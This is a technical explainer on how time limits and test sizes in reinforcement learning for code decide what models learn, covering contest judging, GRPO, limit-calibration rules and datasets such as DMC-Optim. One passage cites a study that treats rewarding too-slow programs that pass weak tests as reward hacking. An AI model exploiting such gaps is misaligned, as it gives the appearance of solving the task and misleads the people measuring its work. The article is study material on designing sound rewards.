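# Time limits in reinforcement learning for code: how timeouts are rewarded and what models learn from them

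## What a time limit tests, and where it enters the reward

Reinforcement learning for code trains language models to write programs. The model writes a program, a computer runs it on a set of tests, and the training software converts the result into a number, the reward, which it uses to make similar programs more or less likely in the model's later output. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues) proposed test results as a training signal when most code models learned only by predicting the next token of existing programs. By the time of *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), rewarding programs that pass hidden tests was established practice.

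Every test run has a time limit, the longest a program may run on one test before the judge (the software that runs the tests) stops it. A limit is necessary because generated programs sometimes loop forever. It also tests efficiency, since a program that would reach the right answer too late fails. It is less clear whether models learn to write efficient algorithms as a result. Chambon and colleagues cite results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on a benchmark that checks how a program's running time grows with its input. The model solved 70.0% of the problems when only correctness counted, and 43.5% when its solution also had to have the best growth rate.

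Nearly all the evidence comes from competitive programming, in which contestants solve short, self-contained algorithmic problems in a limited time. The tests take little compute to run and check correctness and speed together, and thousands of human solutions exist for comparison.

### How a contest judges a program

A contest problem describes a task, the format of the input and the largest input a program must handle. It comes with a time limit, a memory limit and a few small examples. The tests that decide the result are hidden. The *Judging Notes* (2025) of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) guarantee that every test respects the stated bounds. Contestants can rely on those bounds, but they have to assume that some hidden test reaches them.

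Kattis' *How judging is done* describes the procedure at Kattis, an online judge. The judge compiles the program and runs it on one test at a time, starting it afresh for each. It checks the output only if the run finishes without crashing or exceeding the time or memory limit. Judging stops at the first error, which becomes the verdict: "Wrong Answer", "Run Time Error", "Memory Limit Exceeded" or, for a timeout, "Time Limit Exceeded" (TLE). A TLE therefore doesn't show whether the program would have answered that test correctly given more time.

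The limit applies to each test separately, so one slow test is enough to cause a timeout. Kattis gives the example of a two-second limit and three tests. A program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds stays within the limit, although it runs for almost five seconds in total. A program that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds times out, although its total is much lower. Kattis also counts processor time across all of a program's threads, so a contestant gains nothing by splitting the work between them.

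### From running time to complexity

The judge times the program on some inputs and never examines the algorithm. This tests the algorithm only because the running times of different methods grow at very different rates as the input gets larger. Programmers describe that growth with big-O notation. A method is O(n²), or quadratic, if the number of steps it needs on an input of size n grows no faster than n², up to a constant factor.

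Suppose the task is to find the smallest difference between any two numbers in a list of n. The direct method compares every pair, which takes about n² steps. A faster method sorts the list in about n log n steps and then compares only neighbours, because the two closest numbers are next to each other in a sorted list. Both methods give the right answer on every list.

Converting steps to seconds requires a rough speed for the machine. The USACO Guide, a training site for the USA Computing Olympiad, suggests 10^8 steps a second as a conservative figure. At that speed, and with logarithms to base 2, the two methods compare as follows.

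| Numbers in the list | Direct method | Sorting method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^6 steps, 0.01 s | 10^4 steps, 0.0001 s |
| 14,000 | 2 × 10^8 steps, 2 s | 1.9 × 10^5 steps, 0.002 s |
| 200,000 | 4 × 10^10 steps, 400 s | 3.5 × 10^6 steps, 0.035 s |

The olympiad allows C++ programs two seconds. At n = 1,000 both methods finish almost instantly, so the time limit does not distinguish between them. The direct method reaches the limit at around 14,000 numbers. With 200,000 numbers, it would need 80 seconds even at the faster rate of 5 × 10^8 steps a second, which the USACO Guide gives for well-written code.

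*Rule of 100 Million* (Wen, 2026) describes how experienced competitors can tell within seconds of seeing a problem statement roughly what kind of solution it needs, because they can infer from the input bounds how fast the algorithm must be. A model in training could in principle do the same. The contest problems collected to train a 32-billion-parameter model in *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) typically include both the input bounds and the time limits.

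The test remains indirect, and it catches gross inefficiency much better than mild inefficiency. Running time also depends on the processor and on constant factors, which the University of Porto warns its students about beside a similar table. Neither is large enough to close the gap between 400 seconds and 0.035 seconds. But at this size, a method that needs n (log n)² steps does only about 18 times the work of an n log n method. A slow programming language can make a program that much slower on its own, so the running time doesn't show which of the two was the cause.

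### The training loop

A training pipeline tests the model's code with the same kind of judge that programming contests use, and a learning algorithm updates the model based on the results. Many pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems.

For each problem, the model writes several programs, which together form a rollout group. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 16, with 64 problems per batch. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs each program on the problem's tests and returns verdicts, which a fixed rule turns into a reward. Under the simplest rule, the binary reward, a program earns 1 if it passes every test within the limits and a failure value, usually 0 or −1, otherwise.

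The algorithm does not use these rewards directly. It compares each program with the rest of its group and computes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of program i, G is the number of programs in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much a single update can change these probabilities.

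Suppose a group for the closest-numbers problem contains eight programs: two that sort, three that use the direct method without a bug, and three that give wrong answers. If the tests include a list of 200,000 numbers, the direct method times out and only the two sorting programs pass. With a binary reward of 1 or 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each sorting program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. If the longest list in the tests has 1,000 numbers, five programs pass. The mean rises to 0.625, and all five get +0.77, including the three that use the direct method. With the same model, programs and time limit, the update discourages the direct method when the tests include the long list and encourages it when they don't.

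Only relative rewards count in the formula, so a failure value of −1 produces exactly the same advantages as a failure value of 0 when every other program earns 1. *CWM* leaves out the division by the standard deviation because that division biases training according to the difficulty of the problem, so in its variant the size of the gap does affect the advantages. In basic GRPO, every token of a program receives the same advantage, so the update doesn't single out the nested loop that used up the time. The model can learn to connect such loops with lower rewards only from many groups in which programs with them did worse than programs without them.

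When every program in a group gets the same reward, the problem contributes nothing to the update. Each reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero. The bottom is zero too, which is why Li and colleagues add a small constant to it. The advantage is therefore zero, and so is the gradient. This happens on easy problems, where every program passes, and on hard ones, where none does. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system tested on mathematics, reports that the share of all-correct groups kept growing during training. The system samples extra problems and discards every group that is entirely right or entirely wrong. Adding this filter, the last of several changes, raised the model's score on a competition benchmark from 42 to 50.

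A time limit can teach efficiency directly only when some programs in the group meet it and others exceed it. If all eight programs use the direct method and time out, the binary reward does not push the model towards sorting. The same is true if the tests are so small that all eight pass, whatever mixture of methods they use.

### What decides the lesson of a timeout

Four choices in the design of a pipeline determine what a model learns from a timeout:

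- How long the limit is. Engineers can keep the contest's official limit, stretch it, or work one out from the running time of a program known to be correct.
- How large the test inputs are. Chambon and colleagues measured the original tests in their training problems, which came from the DeepMind Code Contests collection, and found an average running time of 0.088 seconds, with 99% of tests under about half a second. On inputs that light, a wasteful program has a good chance of finishing inside any ordinary limit.
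- What reward the verdict gets. A timeout can count the same as a wrong answer, or the pipeline can treat it more leniently.
- How the results of separate tests combine. In one regional ICPC contest, according to ICPC ECNA's *Official Rules*, a submission is correct only if its output is right on all the test data, and the binary reward copies this. The alternative is a pass-rate reward, equal to the fraction of tests passed.

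The time limit, the tests and the reward rule have to be judged together. Suppose a problem has eight small tests and two large ones, and a bug-free quadratic program times out on the large ones. The binary reward gives it 0 and the pass-rate reward gives it 0.8. Removing the two large tests, or raising the time limit from two seconds to ten minutes, would give it 1 under either rule.

### Slow positives and false timeouts

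These choices can cause two kinds of error. The first is a slow positive, a program that passes the tests although it is too slow for the input sizes the problem states, such as the direct method at n = 1,000. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward for such programs as a controlled case of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers wanted. The programs solve the small cases legitimately, but the tests never include inputs large enough to make them too slow.

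A false timeout is the opposite error. It occurs when the judge stops a program whose algorithm is efficient enough for the problem, because the language is slow, the machine is busy or the limit is too low. This can happen in human contests too, and the International Olympiad in Informatics' 2025 *Contest Rules* warn that a second evaluation may change the score of a solution that runs very close to the limit. Timing can vary much more on training clusters than on contest machines. When Chambon and colleagues timed programs on the same machines that were running the training, rerunning unchanged code moved its speed ranking against human solutions by an average of 41 percentage points. That figure overstates the risk for a pass-or-fail limit, because a small delay can change a program's ranking without making it exceed the limit. But it suggests that verdicts near the limit are unreliable.

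A longer limit lets through more slow positives, and a shorter one causes more false timeouts. Larger inputs make this tradeoff easier. With 200,000 numbers, the direct method fails and sorting passes whether the limit is two seconds or twenty, so engineers can choose a longer limit to allow for slow languages and busy machines. With 1,000 numbers, the two methods differ by about a hundredth of a second, which is less than a Python interpreter may need to start up, so no workable limit can separate them.

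## How the time limit is set

Contest organisers choose a time limit to separate the intended algorithm from slower ones, and they can adjust both the tests and the limit to achieve this. Engineers building a training pipeline usually start from tests someone else wrote, and they run solutions on different machines and often in a different language. They have four main options for the limit: one fixed cap for all problems, the contest's official limit, a multiple of a reference solution's running time, or a measured running time plus a fixed margin. The last two are adapted from what contest judges do.

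### How contest judges calibrate a limit

Judges begin by solving the problem themselves. In *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set*, the ICPC's advice for regional contests, Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues (2026) ask for several independently written reference solutions, programs known to be correct. If the judges want to rule out a simple but inefficient method, such as one that takes n³ steps where n would do, they have to write that program too. It must fail even when coded cleverly, and the guidelines warn that such programs sometimes perform surprisingly well.

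The contest's technical team then runs all these programs in the contest environment and reports two times. One, T_ac, is the time that the slowest solution meant to pass needs on its slowest test. The other, T_tle, is the corresponding time for the fastest solution meant to fail. The limit L goes somewhere between them:

T_ac < L < T_tle

The guidelines leave open where in the gap it should fall. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a draft standard for storing a problem together with its tests and solutions, adds a safety margin on each side:

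2.0 × T_ac ≤ L  and  1.5 × L ≤ T_tle

Both factors are defaults that a problem's author can change. If the author gives no explicit limit, the software takes the smallest whole number of seconds that satisfies both conditions. Together, the factors require the too-slow solution to take at least three times as long as the slowest accepted one, and rounding can raise that requirement. For example, if the slowest accepted solution takes 1.1 seconds, the limit must be at least 2.2 seconds, which rounds up to 3, so the too-slow solution must take at least 4.5 seconds. If it takes only 4, no whole number of seconds works and the problem counts as faulty under the format. The author can then set the limit to 2.5 seconds by hand, or add larger tests to widen the gap between the two running times.

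For the closest-numbers problem with 200,000 numbers, the rule gives a limit of 1 second, because the reference solution, which sorts the numbers, takes 0.035 seconds and the limit rounds up. The limit is 28 times the reference solution's time, but the direct method still fails because it needs 400 seconds. Generous limits are quite normal in contests when the intended solution is fast, and they are safe because the judges have checked that the slow program still fails.

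That check is optional in the Kattis format. If the package contains no too-slow solution, the software treats T_tle as infinite, so the second condition no longer applies. The limit then gives correct programs enough time, but nobody has confirmed that it rules out inefficient ones.

The format's older version, described in Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, has different defaults, with a time multiplier of 5 and a safety margin of 2. Kattis' *Problem Package Format Specification* advises people writing official ICPC problems to assume no more than a subset of that older version, because few systems support the draft. According to Kattis' *Changelog* (2025), version 2025-09 changed how the multipliers are specified and added the option of an explicit time limit. The contest systems all set a separate limit for each problem. The team manual of DOMjudge (2024), the judging software used at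 ICPC regionals such as Yokohama's, also defines a timeout by the maximum time allowed for the problem.

### Official limits and fixed caps

A training pipeline can copy the official limit and so keep the judges' decision about which slow methods should fail. But the judges calibrated that limit using particular tests, machines and languages. At the contest run by CHipCie, the judging machine is identical to the teams' machines, so contestants can trust the times they measure for their own programs. A training cluster doesn't match the contest's machines. On a processor twice as fast as the contest's, a two-second limit allows as much computation as four seconds at the contest. If other jobs slow the program to half its contest speed, the same limit allows only as much as one second would. Kattis recommends multipliers rather than limits in seconds because multipliers are more future-proof.

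The tests matter even more than the processor. If a dataset contains the official limit but only small tests, programs that the judges meant the limit to reject can finish in time.

A fixed cap is simpler still. Every problem gets the same limit, L = c, so the engineers need no reference solution or contest information. A cap reliably stops infinite loops, but it is a crude test of efficiency because the best solutions to different problems require very different amounts of work. In C++, at 10^8 steps a second, a cap of 10 seconds allows 10^9 steps. The sorting method for 200,000 numbers uses about 0.35% of that. Another problem's intended solution might need 5 × 10^8 steps, which takes 5 seconds in C++ and exceeds the cap in any language more than twice as slow. Raising the cap would give slower languages enough time for the second problem but make the limit even looser for the first.

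### What a longer limit costs

Copying a limit to a faster machine, raising a cap and stretching an official limit all multiply the available time by some factor, the limit multiplier m. The benefit to an inefficient program can be calculated exactly.

Suppose a program takes c × n^p seconds on an input of size n, where c depends on the machine, the language and the details of the code. Under a limit of L seconds, the largest input it can handle is

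n_max = (L / c)^(1/p)

Under the stretched limit it is

(mL / c)^(1/p) = m^(1/p) × n_max

The constant c cancels, so the gain depends only on the multiplier and the program's order of growth. The table gives the factor by which the largest manageable input grows.

| Limit multiplier | Linear program (p = 1) | Quadratic program (p = 2) | Cubic program (p = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
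| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

Multiplying the time limit by five lets a quadratic program handle inputs about 2.2 times larger. The direct method for the closest-numbers problem can handle about 14,000 numbers in two seconds and about 31,600 in ten. A test of 200,000 numbers would require a limit 200 times as long as the two-second one. Exponential programs gain even less. If the number of steps doubles with each extra element, a program given five times as much time can handle only two more elements.

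Efficient programs therefore gain the most from a longer limit, so a moderate multiplier guards against false timeouts with little downside, except in two situations.

A more generous time limit can let a slower method pass in two cases. In the first, the largest test is small enough for the slower method to finish within the longer limit but not the shorter one. With 20,000 numbers, the direct method takes 4 seconds, so it fails under a limit of two seconds and passes under ten. In the second, the intended method is only slightly faster than the alternative. Strassen's method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^2.81 steps, while the schoolbook method takes n³. For n = 512 this saves a factor of only 3.3, before counting the extra additions that Strassen's method needs. If a pipeline allowed five times the running time of a Strassen program, the schoolbook method would probably pass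 as well. Larger tests would help very slowly, because each doubling of n widens the gap by a factor of only 8/7.

### A multiple of the reference solution's time

The third option is to set the limit to a multiple of a reference solution's running time, L = m × t_ref. Problems that require more work then get more time. The limit also adapts to the hardware, provided that the reference solution runs on the same machines as the programs being judged.

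How large m should be depends on what the limit is for. Bendib, Aouadj and Baghdadi (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Automatic Code Optimization in the MLIR Compiler*, trained a system that speeds up existing code by choosing among compiler transformations. They stop compilation or execution after 10 times the original code's execution time and return a fixed penalty. This loose limit is enough because their reward, the logarithm of the speedup, already measures speed, so the limit only has to keep very slow code from holding up training. In contrast, when contest programs get a binary reward, the reward depends on speed only through the limit.

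A pure multiple also fails when the reference solution is very fast. The sorting method takes about 0.0001 seconds on 1,000 numbers. Three times that is less than the start-up time of a Python interpreter, so every Python program would time out. Engineers have to add a minimum, which can end up setting the limit for most problems.

The rule that Li and colleagues used in their experiments on pass-rate rewards is an example:

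L = clamp(3 × t_ref, 10 s, 30 s)

The clamp function returns its first argument unless that falls outside the two bounds, in which case it returns the nearer bound. Written out, the rule is L = min(max(3 × t_ref, 10), 30), with times in seconds. It gives different results in different ranges:

- If the reference solution takes less than about 3.3 seconds, three times its running time is below the minimum, and the limit is 10 seconds.
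- Between 3.3 and 10 seconds, the factor of 3 applies. A 5-second reference solution gives a limit of 15 seconds.
- Above 10 seconds, the maximum applies. A 20-second reference solution gets a limit of 30 seconds, only 1.5 times its own running time, and one that takes more than 30 seconds would itself time out.

A problem without a reference solution also gets 10 seconds.

A reference solution that takes 0.2 seconds gets a 10-second limit, fifty times its own running time, so the multiplier of 3 is a poor guide to how strict the rule is. Nearly all the contest tests that Chambon and colleagues timed ran in a fraction of a second. Li and colleagues used different datasets, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, so that finding does not carry over directly. But if their reference solutions were nearly as fast, the rule amounted to a fixed 10-second limit on almost every problem.

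For the 0.2-second reference solution, the minimum raises the limit from 0.6 to 10 seconds. That is about 17 times longer, so a quadratic program can handle inputs about four times larger. The direct method still fails by a wide margin on tests of 200,000 numbers. On tests of 20,000, a version that runs at 10^8 steps a second finishes in 4 seconds and passes, although it would have failed under the 1-second limit from the Kattis defaults.

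Li and colleagues explain that the rule avoids stopping correct but slow programs too early and avoids waiting too long on pathological inputs. Those aims are sensible for a study that compares reward rules, since both rewards use the same limits. They also describe the rule as standard practice in competitive programming, citing the ICPC and DOMjudge. That precedent supports only setting the limit separately for each problem and timing a known solution to do it. ICPC judges also time programs that are supposed to fail, whereas the clamp rule uses only the program that is supposed to pass, as in a Kattis package without a too-slow solution.

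### Measured runs plus a small margin

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed a much tighter limit in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. They trained models to stop recalling a particular algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for shortest paths, and then asked them to solve a problem that calls for it. With a loose limit, slower substitutes would have counted as reinventions. They used the limit to evaluate the models' programs, not to train the models to write code.

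For each algorithm they calibrated a limit from a reference implementation. On every test they started eight runs of it at the same time and averaged the eight running times. The limit is the largest of these averages plus 0.1 seconds:

L = max over tests j of (t_j1 + … + t_j8) / 8, plus 0.1 s

Because the reference times are measured with eight copies running at once, they already include some of the slowdown caused by sharing a machine. Zhao and colleagues also tried to limit that slowdown by running submitted programs on a dedicated judging machine, separate from the language models, and never running more programs at once than the machine has processor cores. They time only the call to the function that the model wrote, so interpreter start-up, reading the input and formatting the output don't count. Similarly, in interactive contest problems, where a contestant's program exchanges messages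 with a program written by the judges, the time that the judges' program uses doesn't count towards the limit, according to *Judging Details 2022* (2022), a handout for contestants.

The next table applies three of these rules to the same reference solutions, with a single accepted solution and the draft defaults for Kattis. The numbers in brackets are the time limits as multiples of the reference time.

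| Reference solution's slowest test | Kattis | Li and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1 s (5×) | 10 s (50×) | 0.3 s (1.5×) |
| 2 s | 4 s (2×) | 10 s (5×) | 2.1 s (1.05×) |
| 5 s | 10 s (2×) | 15 s (3×) | 5.1 s (1.02×) |
| 20 s | 40 s (2×) | 30 s (1.5×) | 20.1 s (1.005×) |

The tight limit caught substitute algorithms, as intended. In one attempt at the shortest-path task, the model stopped looking for a new method and submitted Bellman–Ford, an older algorithm that needs on the order of n³ steps on a dense graph, while the task required on the order of n². The judge stopped it on the first test, after about two seconds.

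Some programs with the same order of growth as the reference also exceeded the limit. One task asks for the element that makes up more than half of a list. The reference keeps a single candidate and a counter. A common alternative counts every element in a hash table, which also takes O(n) steps on average but does more work per element. The hash-table programs that Zhao and colleagues tried timed out on their large stress inputs. They wanted this result because their task also restricted memory, and the hash table uses too much. They add that other algorithms may need an explicit memory check where running time alone does not separate the alternatives. If a training pipeline only required an O(n) method, failing the hash-table programs would be a false timeout.

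A fixed margin of 0.1 seconds can be too strict when the reference solution is slow and too generous when the tests are small. If the reference solution takes 2 seconds, a program that uses the right algorithm but runs 6% slower fails. That may be tolerable on a dedicated machine, but probably not on one that is also running the training. On small tests, 0.1 seconds allows 10^7 steps at 10^8 steps a second, enough for the direct method to compare every pair in a list of about 3,200 numbers. Even with this calibration, the time limit doesn't distinguish sorting from the direct method on shorter lists.

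### Limits calibrated in one language and applied to another

Contest time limits largely reflect the speed of compiled languages such as C++, but models trained on contest problems often write Python. Li and colleagues' experiments, for instance, use Python tasks. An ordinary Python interpreter does much extra work for each step of a program, so a correct algorithm written in Python can exceed a limit that it would easily meet in C++.

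Contest organisers don't promise that every problem can be solved within the time limit in every language. The guidelines by Verhoeff and colleagues divide the contest languages into three families, C/C++, Java/Kotlin and Python 3, and require reference solutions that meet the limits in at least two of them. They state that not every problem need be solvable in every language. In *Judging Details 2021* (2022), the judges told contestants that they had solved every problem in C++ and Java, but not necessarily in Python. The rules of ICPC Asia Jakarta (2025) warn that a Python solution can be much slower, and don't guarantee that Python or Java solutions will run within the limit, even with the intended algorithm.

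A model that has to answer in Python can't switch to C++ when a time limit is too tight, as a human contestant can. If no Python program can meet the limit, every program in the rollout group fails, and under a binary reward the model learns nothing from the problem. If Python can only just meet the limit, the reward depends on details of coding style that have little to do with the algorithm.

One remedy is to include a Python program among the reference solutions. Under the Kattis rule, the slowest accepted solution determines the limit, so a slow Python solution raises it for everyone. Suppose the C++ reference takes 0.4 seconds and the fastest solution that should fail, also in C++, takes 5 seconds. The limit is 1 second. If the judges add a Python reference that takes 3 seconds, the limit has to be at least 6 seconds, and the C++ program that should fail now passes. The judges then have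 to enlarge the tests until that program exceeds the limit again, or stop guaranteeing that the problem can be solved in Python.

A second remedy is a faster interpreter. ICPC Yokohama (2023) and CHipCie both run Python programs with PyPy, which translates frequently used parts of a program into machine code while it runs. This narrows the gap without changing the limit. A pipeline that copies such a contest's limit but uses the standard interpreter therefore effectively gives its programs less time than human contestants had.

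Judges can also set a different limit for each language. *A question about the SPOJ/Codechef online judge*, an undated forum post by a user of the contest site CodeChef, reports that the site's default time multiplier for functional languages such as Haskell and Scala is 1, so they get no extra time. It also cites limits of 8 seconds per test for Haskell and 16 for Scala in functional programming contests on HackerRank, another contest site. One forum post is weak evidence of either site's current rules, but the figures suggest how large such allowances can be and that two slower languages may need quite different ones.

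The earlier derivation shows that an allowance of this kind goes too far only when it exceeds Python's slowdown relative to C++. Suppose Python takes k times as long as C++ for the same algorithm, and the time limit is multiplied by m. A Python program of order n^p can then handle inputs (m/k)^(1/p) times as large as the same algorithm in C++ could under the original limit. If m equals k, the test is exactly as strict as the contest intended. If m is smaller, the test is stricter, and some efficient Python programs will time out. If m is larger, the problem is easier for Python than it was for C++.

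Suppose Python is k = 16 times slower than C++, and an official limit of two seconds is multiplied by five to give ten. An intended solution that takes 0.5 seconds in C++ takes 8 in Python, so it passes only under the longer limit. The direct, quadratic method on 20,000 numbers takes 64 seconds in Python and still fails, but in C++ it takes 4 seconds and now passes. A pipeline that accepts both languages therefore needs two limits. The 10-second minimum in Li and colleagues' rule likewise gives a Python program about as much computation as 0.6 seconds would give a C++ program. This minimum is very loose for a problem whose Python reference solution takes 0.2 seconds, but it may be stricter than the original contest's official limit.

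The factor k varies between programs because Python's built-in functions are compiled code. One program that Zhao and colleagues examined solves the majority task quickly by picking a few elements from the list and calling Python's built-in counting function on each. A program that made the same call for every element would take quadratic time, but its inner loop would run at close to compiled speed. It would get nearly the full benefit of a stretched limit, while an efficient algorithm written with explicit Python loops would be slowed by the full factor k. For the matrix task, Zhao and colleagues block numpy, a library whose compiled routines multiply matrices far faster than Python loops can.

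If the reference solution is written in the same language as the model's code and timed on the machines that will judge that code, there is no need to guess k. Zhao and colleagues do this with Python throughout. The multiplier can then be much smaller, because it has to cover only differences in coding style and machine load, not the difference between C++ and Python.

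## Why a time limit needs large test inputs

In the closest-numbers problem, a two-second limit stops the direct method only if at least one test has more than about 14,000 numbers. Training datasets often have no test that large.

### Slow positives in the AlphaCode dataset

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that generated a very large number of programs for each contest problem and submitted at most ten. To train and evaluate it, the team compiled the CodeContests dataset, largely from the contest site Codeforces. Chambon and colleagues later built on the same dataset under the name DeepMind Code Contests.

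Li, Choi and colleagues counted slow positives separately from false positives, which pass the tests but give wrong answers on other valid inputs. Their slow positives include programs that need too much memory. They picked 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had solved and examined one passing program for each by hand. They did this for the tests they had originally collected and again for the final dataset, which also included generated tests.

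| Result of the manual check | Original tests | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 62% | 4% |
| Slow positive | 26% | 42% |
| Correct and fast enough | 12% | 54% |

The published table gives only the false positive rates and the combined rates of both errors (88% and 46%), so the slow positive rates here are the combined rates minus the false positive rates. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites 46% as the share of slow programs alone, but that figure includes the 4% of programs that were wrong.

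The added tests nearly eliminated false positives but left many slow programs undetected. Li, Choi and colleagues made these tests by flipping bits in existing inputs, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or changing characters. They kept a mutated input if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it. These edits add variety but barely change an input's length, and the original inputs were short. Codeforces doesn't display a test in full if it is longer than about 400 characters, so the largest tests were missing from the collected data. A 400-character input has room for about 200 one-digit numbers, and the direct method processes a list that long in about 0.0004 seconds.

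The final dataset averaged 204 tests per problem. The time limit applies to each test separately, so 200 small tests limit running time no more than one small test does.

The rise from 26% to 42% doesn't mean that the added tests made matters worse, because the sample contained fewer wrong programs and so had more room for slow ones. Among the programs that gave right answers, the slow share fell from 13 of 19 to 21 of 48. The samples are small, and with 21 slow programs out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 29% to 56%. The model also had up to a million attempts at each problem, which gave it many chances to produce a flawed program that passed weak tests. The 42% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary passing programs, but it is still relevant to reinforcement learning, which also samples programs repeatedly and reinforces whatever passes.

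### How long the tests run

Chambon and colleagues timed correct, human-written Python solutions to the 1,000 problems they used for training. They compared the original tests with two sets they had generated. The correctness tests are meant to catch wrong answers, and the optimization tests are meant to make programs run longer.

| Tests | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Tests over 1 s |
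|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.065 s | 0.088 s | 0.145 s | 0.463 s | 0.4% |
| Correctness | 0.066 s | 0.137 s | 0.407 s | 1.378 s | 1.5% |
| Optimization | 0.099 s | 0.334 s | 1.296 s | 3.710 s | 6.9% |

The original tests have a median length of between 18 and 31 characters, counting input and output together, depending on whether they came from the problem statement, the hidden tests or the mutation procedure. The optimization tests have a median length of 928 characters.

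Chambon and colleagues ran programs under a hard limit of 10 seconds. On a test at the 95th percentile of the original set, a program could take almost 70 times as long as the human solutions and still finish in time. On the optimization tests, it could take only about 8 times as long at the 95th percentile and less than 3 times as long at the 99th.

Half of the optimization tests still finish in under 0.1 seconds. Chambon and colleagues explain that some problems have no valid inputs that would take a second. But a short running time doesn't prove that a test is too small, because the times are for correct solutions, many of which are efficient. At the speed assumed earlier, sorting 200,000 numbers takes only 0.035 seconds, while the direct method easily exceeds the time limit on the same test.

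They also measured how much the running times of a problem's tests differ from one another. For each test they averaged the times of the correct human solutions, and then computed

spread = (third quartile − first quartile) / median

across the problem's tests. A problem qualifies if the spread is at least 0.3, which means that the middle half of its tests covers a range of at least 30% of the median time. In a group of 2,423 problems, at most 3.8% qualified on any category of original tests. With the optimization tests, 48.2% did.

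Chambon and colleagues' measure compares tests with each other rather than comparing human solutions, because the result would then depend on which solutions the dataset happened to contain. The measure suits rewards that rank programs by speed, which work best with tests of many different lengths. A plain time limit doesn't need that variety. If one test out of a hundred has 200,000 numbers and the rest are tiny, the spread is close to zero, but the limit still stops the direct method. The 48.2% may therefore understate the share of problems with tests that a time limit can use.

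### How DMC-Optim was built

The dataset of problems and their added tests is called DMC-Optim. Chambon and colleagues started from 12,275 problems. They removed any that overlapped with their planned evaluation benchmarks and kept only those with both correct and incorrect Python solutions. Then they reran the solutions to confirm their labels, which left 3,928 problems.

To produce the new inputs, a version of the language model CWM 32B received each problem statement with one correct human solution and wrote a Python program that generates random valid inputs. It made ten attempts per problem, and the pipeline called each successful generator 15 times. For the optimization tests, these calls produced five edge cases, five large inputs and five inputs similar to the examples in the problem statement. The correctness tests used small inputs instead of the large ones.

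The expected outputs came from human solutions, not from the model. The pipeline ran up to ten human solutions on the 15 inputs and kept the set only if at least two of them produced identical outputs on every input. This yielded 352,740 optimization tests.

A further filter removed tests that too many correct solutions failed, with a different threshold for each set. A correctness test was a candidate for removal if more than 20% of correct solutions timed out on it. In one problem, slow generated inputs had cut the pass rate of correct solutions from 100% to under 12%. The threshold for optimization tests was 90%, because these tests are meant to fail the slowest correct solutions. A pipeline that applies the 20% threshold to all its tests can delete the ones that check efficiency.

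After filtering, 2,723 problems had both kinds of generated tests. Of these, 1,302 had enough spread in their running times. Chambon and colleagues split those into 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation.

### The p-score

A pass rate doesn't show how fast the passing programs are, so Chambon and colleagues compare each generated program with the human solutions to the same problem. On every optimization test, they rank the program by running time among the human solutions. They then average these ranks and place the average on a leaderboard of the human solutions' average ranks. The program's position, q, runs from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest.

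A program counts towards the score p_τ if it is correct and q is at most τ/100. If the model writes n programs for each problem, and m_τ(x) of those for problem x meet both conditions, the score for a single attempt is

p_τ = average over all problems x of m_τ(x) / n

Chambon and colleagues sampled 20 programs per problem. If 12 are correct and 5 of those rank in the fastest half, the problem contributes 60% to p100 and 25% to p50.

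A program counts as correct here if it passes every original and generated correctness test and never crashes or gives a wrong answer on an optimization test. It can time out on an optimization test and still count as correct. The p100 score therefore measures only correctness, while p50, p30 and p10 also require increasing speed.

Qwen 2.5 7B, trained with a correctness reward on the original tests, scored 43.5% on p100, 18.0% on p50, 7.7% on p30 and 1.9% on p10. About 41% of its correct programs ranked in the fastest half and about 4% in the fastest tenth, compared with the 50% and 10% expected if they had been as fast as the human ones. Adding both sets of generated tests to training raised p100 to 46.9% and p50 to 20.6%, so the share of correct programs in the fastest half rose only to about 44%.

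The p-score measures an algorithm's order of growth only indirectly. If most human solutions to a problem use the best known method, reaching the fastest 30% may depend on reading input quickly or on other constant factors.

### Why timeouts on LiveCodeBench reveal little

Chambon and colleagues decided against using timeouts to compare models on LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark of contest problems. Its tests are typically tens of characters long, compared with about a thousand in DMC-Optim. It also has fewer tests per problem, about 35 compared with 122.

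One reported reason that small test inputs make timeouts uninformative is that few runs last long enough to be affected by the limit. About the same share of runs take longer than 2 seconds as take longer than 10, so moving the limit within that range makes little difference.

Fixed delays also make up much of each measured running time. When Chambon and colleagues compared stored running times with new ones, they found a constant offset of 53 milliseconds. A delay of that size would equal at least half the measured time in 76% of LiveCodeBench runs.

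The third is that a timeout depends only on whether the program's slowest test exceeds the limit. Chambon and colleagues simulated comparisons between two correct programs, one 20% slower on average. On short tests with random delays of around 0.1 seconds, comparing timeouts identified the faster program only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Counting which program was faster on more of the tests worked better because it used every measurement. However, the simulation tested a small difference in speed, and a pass-or-fail limit is meant to catch much larger ones.

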